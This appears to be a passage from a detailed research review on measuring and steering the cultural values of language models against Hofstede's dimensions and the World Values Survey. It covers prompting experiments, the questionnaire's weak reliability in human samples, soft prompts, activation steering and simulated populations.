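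Both DeepSeek models scored closer to the United States than to China under all six prompts, even though a Chinese company made them. The measure partly explains this, because a score of 50 on every dimension is also closer to the American scores (109 points away) than to the Chinese ones (160). But when prompted in English with no country named, the two models were only 69 and 76 points from the United States, so they resemble its published profile. Among the six models, GPT-4.1 was the exception, coming within 89 points of China when prompted in Chinese with no country named.

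Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, ran a much larger experiment with ten models, 11 countries and 11 languages. They collected 332,640 responses to 63 questions, 24 from the VSM 2013 and 39 from the World Values Survey. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

In such comparisons, a badly translated question can look like a cultural difference. Hofstede's website publishes translations by volunteers "without quality control", according to its page *VSM 2013*. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked native speakers to check every prompt, but even official translations differed. For example, the Arabic version of the World Values Survey's question about casual sex refers to sex outside a formal relationship.

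They left the constant C at 0 and calculated, for each dimension, the correlation between a model's scores for the 11 countries and the published scores. The averages over the ten models come from the preprint, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025):

| Dimension | Local language only | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
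| Power distance | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Masculinity | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

The language alone changed the answers about as much as naming the country did, but mostly in ways unrelated to how the countries differ. Cao and colleagues had found that ChatGPT generally matched a culture better in its own language, so the result may vary between models. With only 11 countries, a single correlation must be above about 0.60 to be unlikely to result from chance, and only the top three dimensions reach that, with an English prompt.

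A correlation across countries measures only how well a model arranges them on one dimension. The model could arrange them well and still place all of them too near the Netherlands, so its answers as an Indian might not resemble those of Indians. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté therefore also compared whole sets of answers, using 23 of the World Values Survey questions. Naming the country in English worked about as well as naming it in the local language. The model's answers had average correlations of 0.55 and 0.57, respectively, with those of people from the named country.

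These averages hide a strong bias. Whatever country the prompt named, the models' answers usually resembled those of people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. When models answered in English as an Indian, their answers correlated at 0.20 with those of Indians and 0.72 with those of Americans. When they answered as an Arab person, the correlation was 0.48 with Egyptians' answers and 0.67 with Iranians'. When they answered as a Japanese person, the correlation with Japanese people's answers was 0.74, but real Japanese answers to these 23 questions are fairly close to German and American ones, so the models needed to change their answers little to match them.

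The models also understated some of the largest differences between countries. The 11 countries' average views on whether abortion is justifiable have a standard deviation equal to 45% of their mean. For the models, with the country named in English, the figure was 18%. However, GPT-5 exaggerated the gap between Japan and the United States on the VSM, so in similar experiments models can understate differences on one subject and exaggerate them on another.

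### One constant and five answer options

Luther and Brown chose constants that centre each dimension on 50, so every score on a dimension depends on the lowest and highest ones. For indulgence, these were DeepSeek V3.1 as an Iranian (−13) and Llama 3.1 as a French person (113). The next highest score was 93, so leaving out the French persona would have raised every other indulgence score by about 10 points. The companion study used other constants and smaller samples, which probably helps explain why DeepSeek V3.1 was 76 points from the United States there but only 52 in *The American Ghost in the Machine*.

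The constant C can create a match by itself. Each formula subtracts some answers from others, so a model that gave the same number to all 24 questions would score C on every dimension. For masculinity, C was 67.85. GPT-5 scored exactly 67.85 both by default and when answering as an American, so its answers to the four masculinity questions cancelled out. This counts as a close match because it is within 6 points of the published American score of 62, although the answers show no leaning either way.

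The five answer options can also make a model's scores jump. One step on a single question can move a dimension by 25, 35 or 40 points, depending on the question's weight. This hardly matters in a human sample, because people choose different options and the average changes smoothly, but a model often chooses the same option every time. Llama 3.1's default individualism score was 41.95, which is the constant of 6.95 plus exactly 35, and its other five default scores fit the same pattern. The model evidently gave the same answers in all 50 runs, even at the maximum temperature. When the prompt named Japan, its power distance score rose by exactly 35, which a one-step change on one question would explain.

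Fifty runs of this kind contain no more information than one. They also omit differences within the country, since 50 Japanese employees would not all give identical answers. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found the same tendency at more ordinary settings. In 12 repeated runs, an average of 87% of answers matched the most common one.

Models can also interpret a question in more than one way. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked GPT-4 how important leisure time was in its life, without telling it to answer as a human. Sometimes it chose 1 (very important), and sometimes it chose 4 (not at all important) and explained that an AI doesn't need leisure. Averaging these answers mixes responses given as a human with responses given as an AI. The researchers excluded prompts without the instruction to answer as a human from their main analysis and recommended that others take the same care. They also cite evidence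 that models tend to favour the first option in a list, or change their answers when the format changes.

The order of the questions seems to matter less. When Zhong and colleagues varied it, each model's values stayed fairly consistent within one language. Switching between Chinese and English had more effect, as did model size. Versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters differed from one another more than Llama 2 differed from Mixtral, another company's model. A finding about "Llama" or "GPT" may therefore apply only to the version tested.

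### How people score on the same questionnaire

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), another study of this type, describes Hofstede's questionnaire as "the gold standard of cultural studies". Gerlach and Eriksson found that it works badly on people. They asked 22,863 people in 57 countries, mostly students, the 12 VSM 2013 questions that make up the scales for individualism, power distance and indulgence.

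They first checked whether the four questions in each scale measure the same thing. If they do, a country with a high average on one question should tend to have high averages on the others, once the researchers have reversed the questions that point the other way. Cronbach's alpha summarises this in one number. For four questions it is

alpha = 4r / (1 + 3r)

where r is the average correlation between pairs of questions, here calculated across countries. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70, which requires an r of about 0.37.

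| Scale | Alpha | Average correlation between its questions | Correlation with published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Answers to the individualism questions are almost uncorrelated with one another. Answers to the power distance questions tend to be negatively correlated, so adding them up makes little sense.

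The scales did not reproduce the published scores, although Gerlach and Eriksson had considered, before analysing the data, that a scale could do so even if its questions were inconsistent. All three correlations were so weak that the true values could be zero. Newer scores did not help much. With the pooled results that Taras and colleagues calculated for the 2000s, the correlation was 0.41 for individualism and 0.14 for power distance.

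Only one of the four power distance questions correlated reasonably well with the published scores (0.54). It is about whether firms should avoid giving a subordinate two bosses, and it is also the only one that resembles a question in the original survey. The question about fear of contradicting the boss, which is the closest to what the Japanese user wants to know, had a correlation of only 0.14.

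A model that answered exactly as these people did could therefore fail the alignment test. Published power distance scores have a standard deviation of about 23. Suppose the scores from the new questionnaire have the same spread, follow a bell curve, and correlate with the published ones at 0.17. Even with the best possible constant, the differences between the two sets would have a standard deviation of 23 × √(2 × (1 − 0.17)) = 29.6. The average distance would then be about 24 points, well above the limit of 15 for strong alignment. Luther and Brown's models averaged 25 over all six dimensions, so on this estimate a model that imitated real people perfectly would have scored hardly any better.

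Hofstede died in 2020, before this study appeared, but he had often answered similar criticism. In 2013 he argued that new samples reproduce the differences between countries but not the scores. That argument doesn't work as a defence of the VSM 2013 here, because a correlation depends only on the differences, and adding 20 points to every country's score would leave it unchanged. A defender could still object that the samples were poorly matched, since students, like IBM's staff, may be a narrower elite in a poor country than in a rich one.

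Gerlach and Eriksson made two checks that bear on this objection. They repeated the reliability analysis with 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, a much more uniform group, and alpha rose only to 0.13, −0.34 and 0.37. They also compared their participants with the nationally representative samples of the World Values Survey on a different measure, of how much people value autonomy. The correlation across 46 countries was 0.65, so the participants did reflect real national differences on at least one subject, although that subject wasn't work. Many of them had probably never had a boss to contradict, which could have weakened the results for power distance.

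An older exchange makes it less likely that the students were the main cause. In 2001 Paul Spector and colleagues reported poor reliability for the 1994 version of the questionnaire in 23 countries. Hofstede's main reply was that research had already established the validity of the country scores, so the scale had to be reliable too. That follows only if the new questions measure the same things as the old ones. He also suspected poorly matched samples, but reliability did not improve when Spector and Cary Cooper adjusted for the participants' characteristics. The manual for the 2013 version is more cautious than Hofstede's reply, stating that the reliability of its scores "cannot be proven a priori".

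Gerlach and Eriksson tested only half of the questionnaire, but no comparable evidence supports the other half. Large surveys using other questions have also failed to reproduce the masculinity and uncertainty avoidance dimensions. When a model's VSM scores are far from Japan's published ones, the model may be wrong about Japan, or the questionnaire may not reproduce those scores no matter who answers it.

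### Do models recite the published scores?

In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's experiment, when models answered in English as people of a named country, their answers had an average correlation of 0.78 with the published individualism scores. The correlation for Gerlach and Eriksson's human participants was 0.23. The models' correlations were also higher for power distance (0.62 against 0.17) and indulgence (0.66 against 0.28). If models had only learned how people answer these questions, their answers should not match the published scores so much better than people's answers do.

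One explanation is that models repeat Hofstede's published scores. These appear in textbooks, on websites and in thousands of papers, so they are almost certainly in the models' training data. A model may recognise the questionnaire and give answers that fit the scores. The comparison is only indirect evidence of this, because the models' figures cover 11 countries and the human ones about 50, and a high correlation is easier to get with a few very different countries than with many similar ones. No published study seems to have tested directly whether models are repeating the scores.

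Japan's masculinity score suggests that the models were not simply copying Hofstede's table, and were perhaps repeating countries' reputations instead. The score of 95 is one of the most extreme and best-known numbers in Hofstede's work, yet Luther and Brown's eight models averaged only 41 when they played a Japanese person. To reproduce the 95, a model would have to work backwards through the formula and rate recognition and promotion as much more important than pleasant colleagues and a desirable place to live. A model that associates Japan with harmony would probably rate pleasant colleagues as important. Individualism is easier to reproduce because a model can apply the widespread idea that Westerners are individualists and Asians are not, even without the scores.

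Researchers could separate these explanations by first asking a model to state each country's six scores. If its questionnaire answers were accurate only for the countries whose scores it knew, that accuracy would probably come from reciting memorized scores. They could also survey people in regions that have never had Hofstede scores, such as individual Japanese prefectures, and ask the model to answer as a person from each region.

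## Experiments that train or steer the model

Developers can also supply cultural information without writing it in the prompt, by training the model, putting learned numbers where words would go, or changing the activations while the model runs. These methods can move a model's answers towards a country's survey results, but no published experiment shows that Hofstede's scores caused the improvement. The one method that fits a model directly to those scores often did worse on an outside test than giving the model two stock sentences about the country.

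### Training on invented conversations

Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on everyday conversations that Llama 3.1 70B had generated with a country's Hofstede profile in its instructions. Each conversation had two characters with names, ages, jobs and private goals. In one, a mentor and a mentee discuss a research project, and one of them privately wants it to serve the university's interests. GPT-4 judged whether each conversation was well written and fitted the country's culture. The researchers discarded those it confidently rejected, which left 509 for the five countries.

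This filter favours typical behaviour. A conversation in which a Japanese employee bluntly contradicts her manager may be realistic, but the filter is less likely to keep it if GPT-4 rates it as un-Japanese.

The smaller models learned to produce each character's lines and to state the intention behind a line, with a cultural explanation where one seemed to apply. In a Chinese scene, a security guard directs a tourist to the toilets and offers to take him there. The label attributes the offer to the courtesy that Chinese culture expects towards an older person, though a British guard might do the same. Cultural explanations accompany 53% of the Mexican lines and 45% of the Chinese ones, but only 30% of the British ones, so the training data treats Mexican and Chinese behaviour as more cultural than British behaviour.

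For the test, the researchers took the demographic details of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents per country and had the models answer 44 questions as each of them. They compared the answers using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, a model that answers yes 98% of the time has a divergence of about 0.60, and one that answers yes 95.5% of the time has about 0.51.

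Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.601 to 0.511 on average, and the share of its answers that matched the individual respondent's rose from 31.6% to 39.7%. Qwen 2.5 7B got slightly worse, from 0.482 to 0.488, but even before training it was closer to the survey than Llama was after training. The other five models improved by 0.005 to 0.043.

The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on other material to find out what produced the gain:

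| Training data | Divergence (lower is better) | Answers matching the individual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6% |
| Conversations and intentions | 0.511 | 39.7% |
| The same, without the filter | 0.564 | 36.1% |
| Conversations only | 0.570 | 34.5% |
| Intentions only | 0.604 | 31.2% |
| Conversations about maths problems | 0.582 | 32.6% |
| Conversations based on Wikipedia pages about the cultures | 0.601 | 32.4% |
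| Role-play in which characters share cultural facts | 0.613 | 31.5% |

Social scenes clearly worked better than facts about festivals and food. But the maths conversations, which have almost no cultural content, produced about a fifth of the improvement in divergence. Two of the six models that improved, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, gained less than this from the full method, so their results are weak evidence of cultural learning.

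None of these comparisons removes the Hofstede profile. The role-play about cultural facts was generated by the same procedure, apparently with the profile still in the instructions, and it did not help. That suggests the profile isn't enough by itself, but the social scenes might have worked just as well without it. The instructions also described each country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, whose two axes are calculated from the World Values Survey. The test used the same survey, so that description could account for some of the gain. Generating the scenes again with no profile, and then with another country's profile, would help to show whether the profile contributes.

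*Bridging Cultural Nuances in Dialogue Agents through Cultural Value Surveys* (2024) describes an earlier dataset that labels each conversation with its country's six Hofstede scores, for use in improving and evaluating dialogue systems. Because the scores are separate from the dialogue, a researcher can delete them and measure the difference. Removing a profile that shaped the conversations themselves would require generating them again.

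### Prompts made of numbers

A model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. A soft prompt is a series of embeddings that don't correspond to actual words. The software places them before the question, and the model processes them like any other embeddings, with its weights unchanged.

Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, searched for soft prompts that would make a model's questionnaire answers produce a country's published Hofstede scores. Training usually relies on calculating how a small change to each number would affect the error. That doesn't work here, because the error is known only after the model has answered the whole questionnaire. The researchers used a form of organised trial and error called differential evolution:

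1. Start with seven candidate prompts, each ten embeddings long, based on words such as "China", "values" and "collectivistic".
2. Put the VSM 2013 questions to the model with each candidate in place, calculate the six scores, and average their distances from the published ones.
3. Make a rival for each candidate by moving it towards the best candidate and adding the difference between two others.
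4. Keep whichever of the pair has the smaller error, and repeat for up to 50 rounds.

The researchers ran the search for four small models and four countries (Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India). Each search took about 24 hours on average. The error was lower than with country-name prompting for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and country. For Llama 3.1 8B and the United States, the error fell from 21.9 points per dimension to 2.9.

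Some of the errors before tuning look like those of a model that gave few usable answers. Mistral 7B's were 18.0 points for the United States, 26.2 for China and 11.6 for India, while a flat profile of 50 on every dimension would be off by about 18, 27 and 12. The researchers counted any reply they could not match to an answer as the middle option, so part of the gain may come from getting models to respond in the right format. The paper also reports identical errors for China and India on Llama 3.1 8B under all three methods, although the two countries have different published scores, so one set is presumably a copying mistake.

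The larger problem is that the search and the reported error use the same questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, ten embeddings contain 40,960 adjustable numbers, and the search has only six scores to match. A small error shows that the search succeeded, but not how the model would answer questions it wasn't tuned on. Masoud and colleagues accept this. They could not hold out some questions for testing, because each score depends on all four of its questions. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence about people, since real people's answers to the VSM 2013 hardly reproduce the published scores.

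They therefore added tests that the search had not used. On four indices from the World Values Survey, soft prompts came closer to the real country values than country-name prompting in 13 of 16 cases, so some of the effect carried over to the new tests. But in 9 of the 16, two sentences of ordinary text came closer than the soft prompt. For China, the two sentences were that people often put group harmony before individual needs, and that respect for elders and authority is deeply ingrained.

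The paper also reports that soft prompts beat those sentences at ranking the countries in 12 of 16 cases. However, the ranking measure has only one value per model, repeated for each country, so the 12 cases represent three of the four models. On a test of cultural knowledge, the smallest model improved greatly, but Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions about China fell from 63% to 49%.

A closer fit to Hofstede's scores could make the replies worse. In 15 trial runs for China, three language models rated how well the replies suited the country. The run with the smallest error on Hofstede's scores received 10 out of 100, while the other 14 received between 62 and 80. A single run is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to choose a prompt by its questionnaire score alone.

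The sample replies show both stereotyping and inconsistency. With the Saudi prompt, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing a devout Muslim from Mecca descended from the Prophet. Asked to choose between restraint and indulgence, it answered "restraint" with the American prompt and "indulgence" with the Chinese prompt, although Hofstede scores the United States as more indulgent (68) than China (24). With the Indian prompt, the model chose option 1 whether that option was "individualistic" or "collectivistic".

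### Models that negotiate

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, trained a separate model for each of eight countries and had pairs of them negotiate over disputed questions. They used Hofstede's dimensions only to check the models. The training data came from the World Values Survey. Another model rewrote the survey answers as about 150,000 longer questions and replies. If 30% of a country's respondents had chosen an option, about 30% of the examples for that question expressed it. The data therefore preserves disagreement within a country, which a single set of Hofstede scores cannot represent.

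A negotiation works as follows:

1. Each model states guidelines that express its side's values on a question, such as whether parents should have full control over their children's upbringing.
2. The software gives each side's guidelines weights such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. This is a Nash equilibrium, a standard idea in game theory.
3. Each model proposes new guidelines, and the software adds the one with the highest score. A guideline scores well if it is close to the side's original position and to the other side's current one, with a smaller bonus for novelty.
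4. The rounds end when no new proposal raises the score.

On the question about parents, one side began with "Respect Personal Autonomy" and the other with "Respect Family Decisions". After two rounds, both proposed a balance between individual autonomy and cultural sensitivity. The software measures how close the two sides are by numerically comparing the meaning of their sentences, so they can score well by adopting each other's vocabulary without settling what a parent may decide.

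In an ordinary debate between the same models, the conclusions drifted towards the American position, whereas the negotiation produced a more even compromise. But each country stood for a whole region. The model trained on Iraqi answers represented "African-Islamic" culture. Its case against publicly criticising another country's immigration policy rested partly on the good of the Ummah (the worldwide Muslim community), an argument that many Iraqis, let alone Nigerians, would not make.

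The researchers then trained models on the negotiations to prefer the later, more conciliatory statements to the opening ones. The published version, *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reports that such training reduced cultural distances by up to 95.53%. The corresponding experiment in the preprint compares the two models' positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map before and after training, so the figure most likely describes how much closer two models came to each other in the best case.

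If two models started 2.00 units apart on that map and ended 0.09 apart, the distance would have fallen by 95.5%, even if both had moved away from the people they were meant to represent. In the preprint's example, both models moved towards traditional values. Convergence is the aim of a negotiation, but in an assistant meant to serve users in different countries, it would flatten the differences between them.

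The check against Hofstede's dimensions went badly, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that their models capture the distinctive features of each culture. These are the scores of two of the models before any negotiation, next to Hofstede's original scores:

| Dimension | Danish model | Denmark | Russian model | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | −13 | 74 | 110 | 39 |
| Masculinity | 138 | 16 | 100 | 36 |
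| Power distance | −62 | 18 | 0 | 93 |

The Danish model scored as the least individualist of the eight and the Russian model as the most. The choice of constant can't explain this ranking, because all eight models share it. The questionnaire may be as much at fault as the models. Either way, training a model on a country's World Values Survey answers did not give it that country's Hofstede profile.

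### Adding a direction to the activations

The basic formula for activation steering is

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, and the steering vector v is a list of the same length that represents a direction such as "more collectivist". The number α sets how strongly to push in that direction, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. The result, h′, replaces h and goes on to the next layer. Real lists have thousands of entries, but in an example with three, if h is (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), v is (0.4, 0.1, −0.2) and α is 0.5, then h′ is (0.4, −0.95, 0.4).

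To find v, researchers write pairs of texts that describe the same situation but end with opposite reactions. They run both texts through the model, subtract one set of activations from the other, and average the differences over many pairs.

Steering gives a developer finer control than a phrase such as "moderately hierarchical", because α can take any value. It also makes stereotyping harder to correct. If the cultural profile is in the prompt, a model can set it aside when the Japanese user writes that she has already decided to object. A fixed steering vector is applied at the same strength whatever she writes, unless the developer builds in a way to reduce α. Neither she nor anyone reading the prompt could tell that the vector was being used.

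The activations contain information about countries. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify which of 22 countries a statement about culture came from, using only the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The classifier scored 53.2% on a measure that averages performance over the countries, where chance would give 4.5%. But some of the patterns in the activations concern food and farming, such as one that responds to olives and olive oil and is common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. A model can use such patterns to distinguish Greece from Japan without representing anything about how people in either country treat their managers.

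*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) looked for something closer to a Hofstede dimension. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each active only some of the time. To find features for individualism and collectivism, the researchers had a model write short scenarios, each with an individualist and a collectivist reaction in the first person.

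They then turned one such feature up or down. Without steering, the model wrote that independence and interdependence are both crucial but leaned towards interdependence. At a setting of −20, it simply favoured being connected with others. The feature therefore changes what the model writes about individualism in the expected direction, though a sample answer doesn't show how reliably. The feature comes from descriptions of how individual people react, so a country score of 46 doesn't correspond to any setting of it.

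*Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) steered models towards Chinese social values such as civility and patriotism, varying the steering strength α from 0 to 5. The models' ratings for those values dropped sharply once α exceeded 1, which the paper takes as a sign that strong interventions can harm a model's behaviour.

### Moving one dimension without the others

Japan's Hofstede profile combines middling scores on some dimensions with extreme ones on others. To reproduce it by steering, a developer would have to set each dimension separately. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tested whether two dimensions can be set separately. They used the axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map rather than Hofstede's dimensions. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression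 values.

They turned survey topics into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. For example, a question about the importance of religion became a choice between supporting and opposing a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the two options, which avoids refusals and vague answers. They used half of the dilemmas to find the steering vectors and the other half to test them, so their results show how steering carries over to new questions, at least in this format.

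The measure of side effects was the movement along the axis that was meant to stay fixed, divided by the movement along the axis that was meant to change. A ratio of 0 would mean no side effect, and a ratio of 1 would mean a side effect as large as the intended effect.

| Model | All dilemmas | Family | Law | Workplace | All dilemmas, steering plus a country prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
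| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Pushing a model one unit along one axis therefore also moved it about three-quarters of a unit along the other. Dang and colleagues call this latent entanglement. A written country profile reduced it noticeably for Llama but only slightly for the other two models. In two of the three, it was worst in the workplace dilemmas, which most resemble the Japanese user's question.

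Steering still helped when combined with a prompt that described the country's survey answers. Together, they brought all three models closer on average to the real positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam than either method did alone. Steering also reduced the models' general ability somewhat, most of all in Gemma, whose accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 60.8% to as low as 53.0%.

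The researchers point out that the two axes are also correlated among real countries, at 0.474. The models may therefore be reflecting a genuine pattern, though they seem to exaggerate it. If both axes are in standard deviations, a country one unit more secular is on average about half a unit further towards self-expression, compared with three-quarters of a unit in the models. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the models' ratio does not include the direction of the side effect.

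The correlation between countries also has exceptions, such as Japan. In the descriptions that Liu and colleagues took from the same map, Japan is at the secular extreme but only moderate on self-expression. Pushing a model far enough towards secular values to match Japan would probably move it too far towards self-expression.

A developer could try to cancel the side effect with a second vector. Suppose each vector moves the model 1 unit along its own axis and 0.8 units along the other. To move the model 1 unit along the first axis alone, the developer would have to add 2.8 times the first vector and subtract 2.2 times the second. Such large multiples may not work, because in the experiment steering had no further effect once α reached about 0.5 or 0.6.

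Six dimensions would make this much harder, because each vector could disturb the other five dimensions, giving 30 possible side effects to measure and correct. No published study appears to have tried this with Hofstede's dimensions, and the survey evidence suggests that they would be difficult to separate. A masculinity vector, for example, would require pairs of texts that contrast "masculine" goals with "feminine" ones, but Minkov found that countries that value one kind more also tend to value the other more.

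Power distance is the Hofstede dimension most relevant to the user who wonders whether to contradict her manager. Minkov found that power distance and individualism form a single dimension. If models link the two as closely as they link the axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, a steering vector meant only to make the advice more respectful of rank would also make it more collectivist. The assistant might then advise her to put her team's interests ahead of her own career.

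## Comparisons of simulated and real populations

A model can give the right average answer for a country and still misrepresent its people, usually by making them too alike. Several 2026 studies compared simulated populations with surveys of real ones, and those that looked at variation within a country found this fault. The studies' results differ on whether models exaggerate or understate the differences between countries, partly because the studies measure different things. Hardly any gave the models Hofstede's scores, so the results apply only indirectly to Hofstede profiles.

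### Right on average

Suppose researchers ask 100 employees in one country how often an employee should contradict her manager, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). They then ask a model to answer as 100 employees from the same country.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real employees | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Simulated employees | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

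The simulation's average matches the real one exactly, but 30 of the real employees chose 4 or 5, and nobody in the simulation did. If the user in Japan is one of those 30, a model that assumes people in her country answer like the simulated ones will misjudge her.

Someone who complains that a model stereotypes a country could mean any of three faults, and each needs its own measure:

| Fault | Measure | Value if the fault is absent |
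|---|---|---|
| Wrong average | Simulated country average minus the real one | 0 |
| Too little variety within a country | Standard deviation of simulated answers divided by that of real answers | 1 |
| Exaggerated differences between countries | Standard deviation of simulated country averages divided by that of real averages | 1 |

The last measure can also fall below 1, which means the model has understated the differences between countries. A single score for cultural alignment can combine all of these measures, so it may not show when a model improves on one and gets worse on another.

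### Do models exaggerate differences between countries?

Language models underestimate how much everyday manners differ between societies. In the Global Study of Everyday Norms, more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour, such as kissing, talking or reading a newspaper, would be in ten situations. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating.

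The standard deviation between societies in the models' estimates was only 43% to 49% of that in the survey data. Within a society, though, the models spread their ratings across the scenarios more widely than real people did, so they weren't simply avoiding extreme numbers. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey averages at 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about such differences. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model recovered the difference between them, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

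Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, reached the opposite result with country-name prompting. They compared whole distributions of answers to six World Values Survey questions in Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States, with 300 simulated respondents per country. Their measure works like this:

1. For each question q and country c, find the share of respondents who chose each option. Call this distribution p(c, q).
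2. Average the distributions of all the countries, giving each country equal weight. Call the result m(q).
3. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence D between p(c, q) and m(q). It is 0 when two distributions are identical and can't exceed 1.
4. Average D over all questions and countries, which gives the cultural divergence, CD.

They then divide the simulated figure by the human one:

CDP = CD(simulated) / CD(human) × 100%

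A result below 100% counts as flattening between countries, and a result above 100% as caricature. The next table gives results for two kinds of prompt. One named only the country where the respondent was born and lives, and the other added a detailed persona with a job, personality, beliefs and hobbies. "Error" is the average divergence between a country's simulated and real answers.

| Model | Error, country name only | CDP, country name only | Error, detailed persona | CDP, detailed persona |
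|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.402 | 289% | 0.339 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.297 | 461% | 0.133 | 28% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.247 | 439% | 0.085 | 27% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.251 | 184% | 0.224 | 14% |

The detailed personas reduced the error for every model but nearly erased the differences between countries. A researcher who looked only at the error would have chosen these personas. The error barely reflects the lost differences because the real countries' answers to these questions are similar. Replacing each country's real answers with the six-country average would produce an error of only 0.022, less than a tenth of the models' typical error. Much of this loss probably occurred because the researchers drew the personas' attributes from the same list for every country, which made a simulated Kenyan as likely as a simulated German to have any given belief.

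The high figures for country names are harder to interpret, because CDP can exceed 100% even when a model doesn't exaggerate any difference between averages. The country in the first example has an average of 3. In a second country, 40 people might answer 1, 30 answer 2, 20 answer 3 and 10 answer 4, for an average of 2. If a model gives everyone in the first country a 3 and everyone in the second a 2, both averages are right, but the simulated distributions no longer overlap and CDP is about 690%.

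With country-name prompting, all 300 simulated respondents from a country receive the same prompt, and in the questionnaire experiments models tended to repeat one answer. Some of the apparent caricature therefore probably reflects too little variety within countries. That would partly reconcile the result with that of Eriksson and colleagues, who compared only averages, although the two studies also used different questions and models. Chae and colleagues point out another limit of their measure, CDP, which could stay the same if two countries swapped places.

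A model can also exaggerate some differences and understate others in the same test. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, gave the VSM 2013 to JEV, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. It answered as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched on age and gender. The table shows the Saudi score minus the American one, in English:

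| Dimension | Hofstede's scores | JEV |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +55 | +36.8 |
| Individualism | −66 | −73.6 |
| Masculinity | −2 | +9.6 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +34 | +15.5 |
| Long-term orientation | +10 | −33.0 |
| Indulgence | −16 | −43.2 |

Compared with Hofstede's published scores, JEV nearly tripled the difference between Saudis and Americans in indulgence, halved it in uncertainty avoidance and reversed it in long-term orientation. But when the researchers combined the dimensions, JEV's answers reproduced 87% of Hofstede's difference, in the right direction. Since the comparison doesn't use people's actual answers, it can't establish how far JEV's answers are from those of real Saudis and Americans.

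### When the country's name outweighs the person

A simulation might recover the missing variety if the model were given more information about each person. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested this on 42 questions from the European Social Survey. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered as 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries, using each respondent's details from the survey.

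Given only a respondent's gender, age and year of birth, Qwen produced country averages that were unrelated to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Further details, such as education, income and political views, did not consistently raise it. Within each country, the models' answers were almost unrelated to those of the individuals they were supposed to represent.

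Wang concludes that the country's name acts as an assumption about the whole country that details about the respondent do not change. This is close to the definition of stereotyping. Larger models may use personal details better, and a list of demographic facts is a weaker cue than a user's own account of what she wants. The models' estimates for whole countries were not very impressive either. A simple average of neighbouring countries' survey results ranked the countries about as well as the models did and came closer to their actual averages.

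The wording of the answer scale also affected the results. When the scale had only numbers, the model ranked countries backwards on some questions where a high number meant disagreement or little of something. Labeling the ends of the scale in words corrected this, so a country's average can be wrong because of the question's format rather than what the model has learned about the country.

### What later training removes

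A model first learns to predict text. In post-training, developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This stage makes many models useful as assistants, but it can also narrow the range of answers they give.

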